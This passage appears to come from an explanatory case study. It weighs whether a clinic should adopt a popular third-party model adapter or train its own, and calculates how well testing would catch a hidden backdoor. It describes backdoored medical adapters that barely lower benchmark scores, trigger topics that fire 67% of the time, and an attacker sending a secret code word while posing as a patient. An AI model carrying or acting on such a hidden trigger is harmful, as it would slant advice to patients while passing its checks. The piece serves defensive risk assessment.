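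The clinic also can't infer from the good score that the popular adapter is safe. The backdoors that Liu and colleagues merged into medical adapters for Llama lowered the average exam score by only about two points. A test with 100 messages could easily miss such a small drop, and the clinic has no clean version of the popular adapter to compare it with.

Using the popular adapter takes less work than training one, but the clinic still has to test it. Preparing 500 training examples at three minutes each takes 25 hours. To test the popular adapter for topic triggers, the clinic could write three questions on each of 150 common illnesses and drugs, then compare the adapter's 450 drafts with the base model's. At a minute each, the comparisons take seven and a half hours. Training its own adapter therefore requires a one-time investment of about 17 more hours of work.

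The test would probably find a backdoor tied to one of the listed topics. The medical backdoor made by Chen and colleagues worked 67% of the time. At that rate, and if the answers are independent, the chance that none of the three questions on the trigger topic would set it off is 0.33³, or about 4%. The nurse would still have to recognize an unexplained brand name as suspicious. If the clinic missed a hay fever backdoor that worked 67% of the time, and received 20,000 messages a year, 400 of them about hay fever, it would get about 268 slanted drafts.

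The clinic should train its own adapter. This takes 17 hours of work, avoids relying on a stranger, and gives up no clear benefit. The clinic's data is also hard to poison. A patient could have put a trigger phrase in a message, but the staff wrote the replies that the adapter learns to imitate.

If the clinic had only 30 old messages, or if the popular adapter produced 95 usable drafts, the clinic could reasonably use the popular adapter instead, pinned to the version it had tested and with no access to patient records or email. The access limit matters because an attacker could pose as a patient and send a secret code word that no test would have included. Without that access, the code word could produce only a bad draft, which the nurse would read before it went back to the attacker. If the clinic later wanted the model to look up records, it should switch to its own adapter first.
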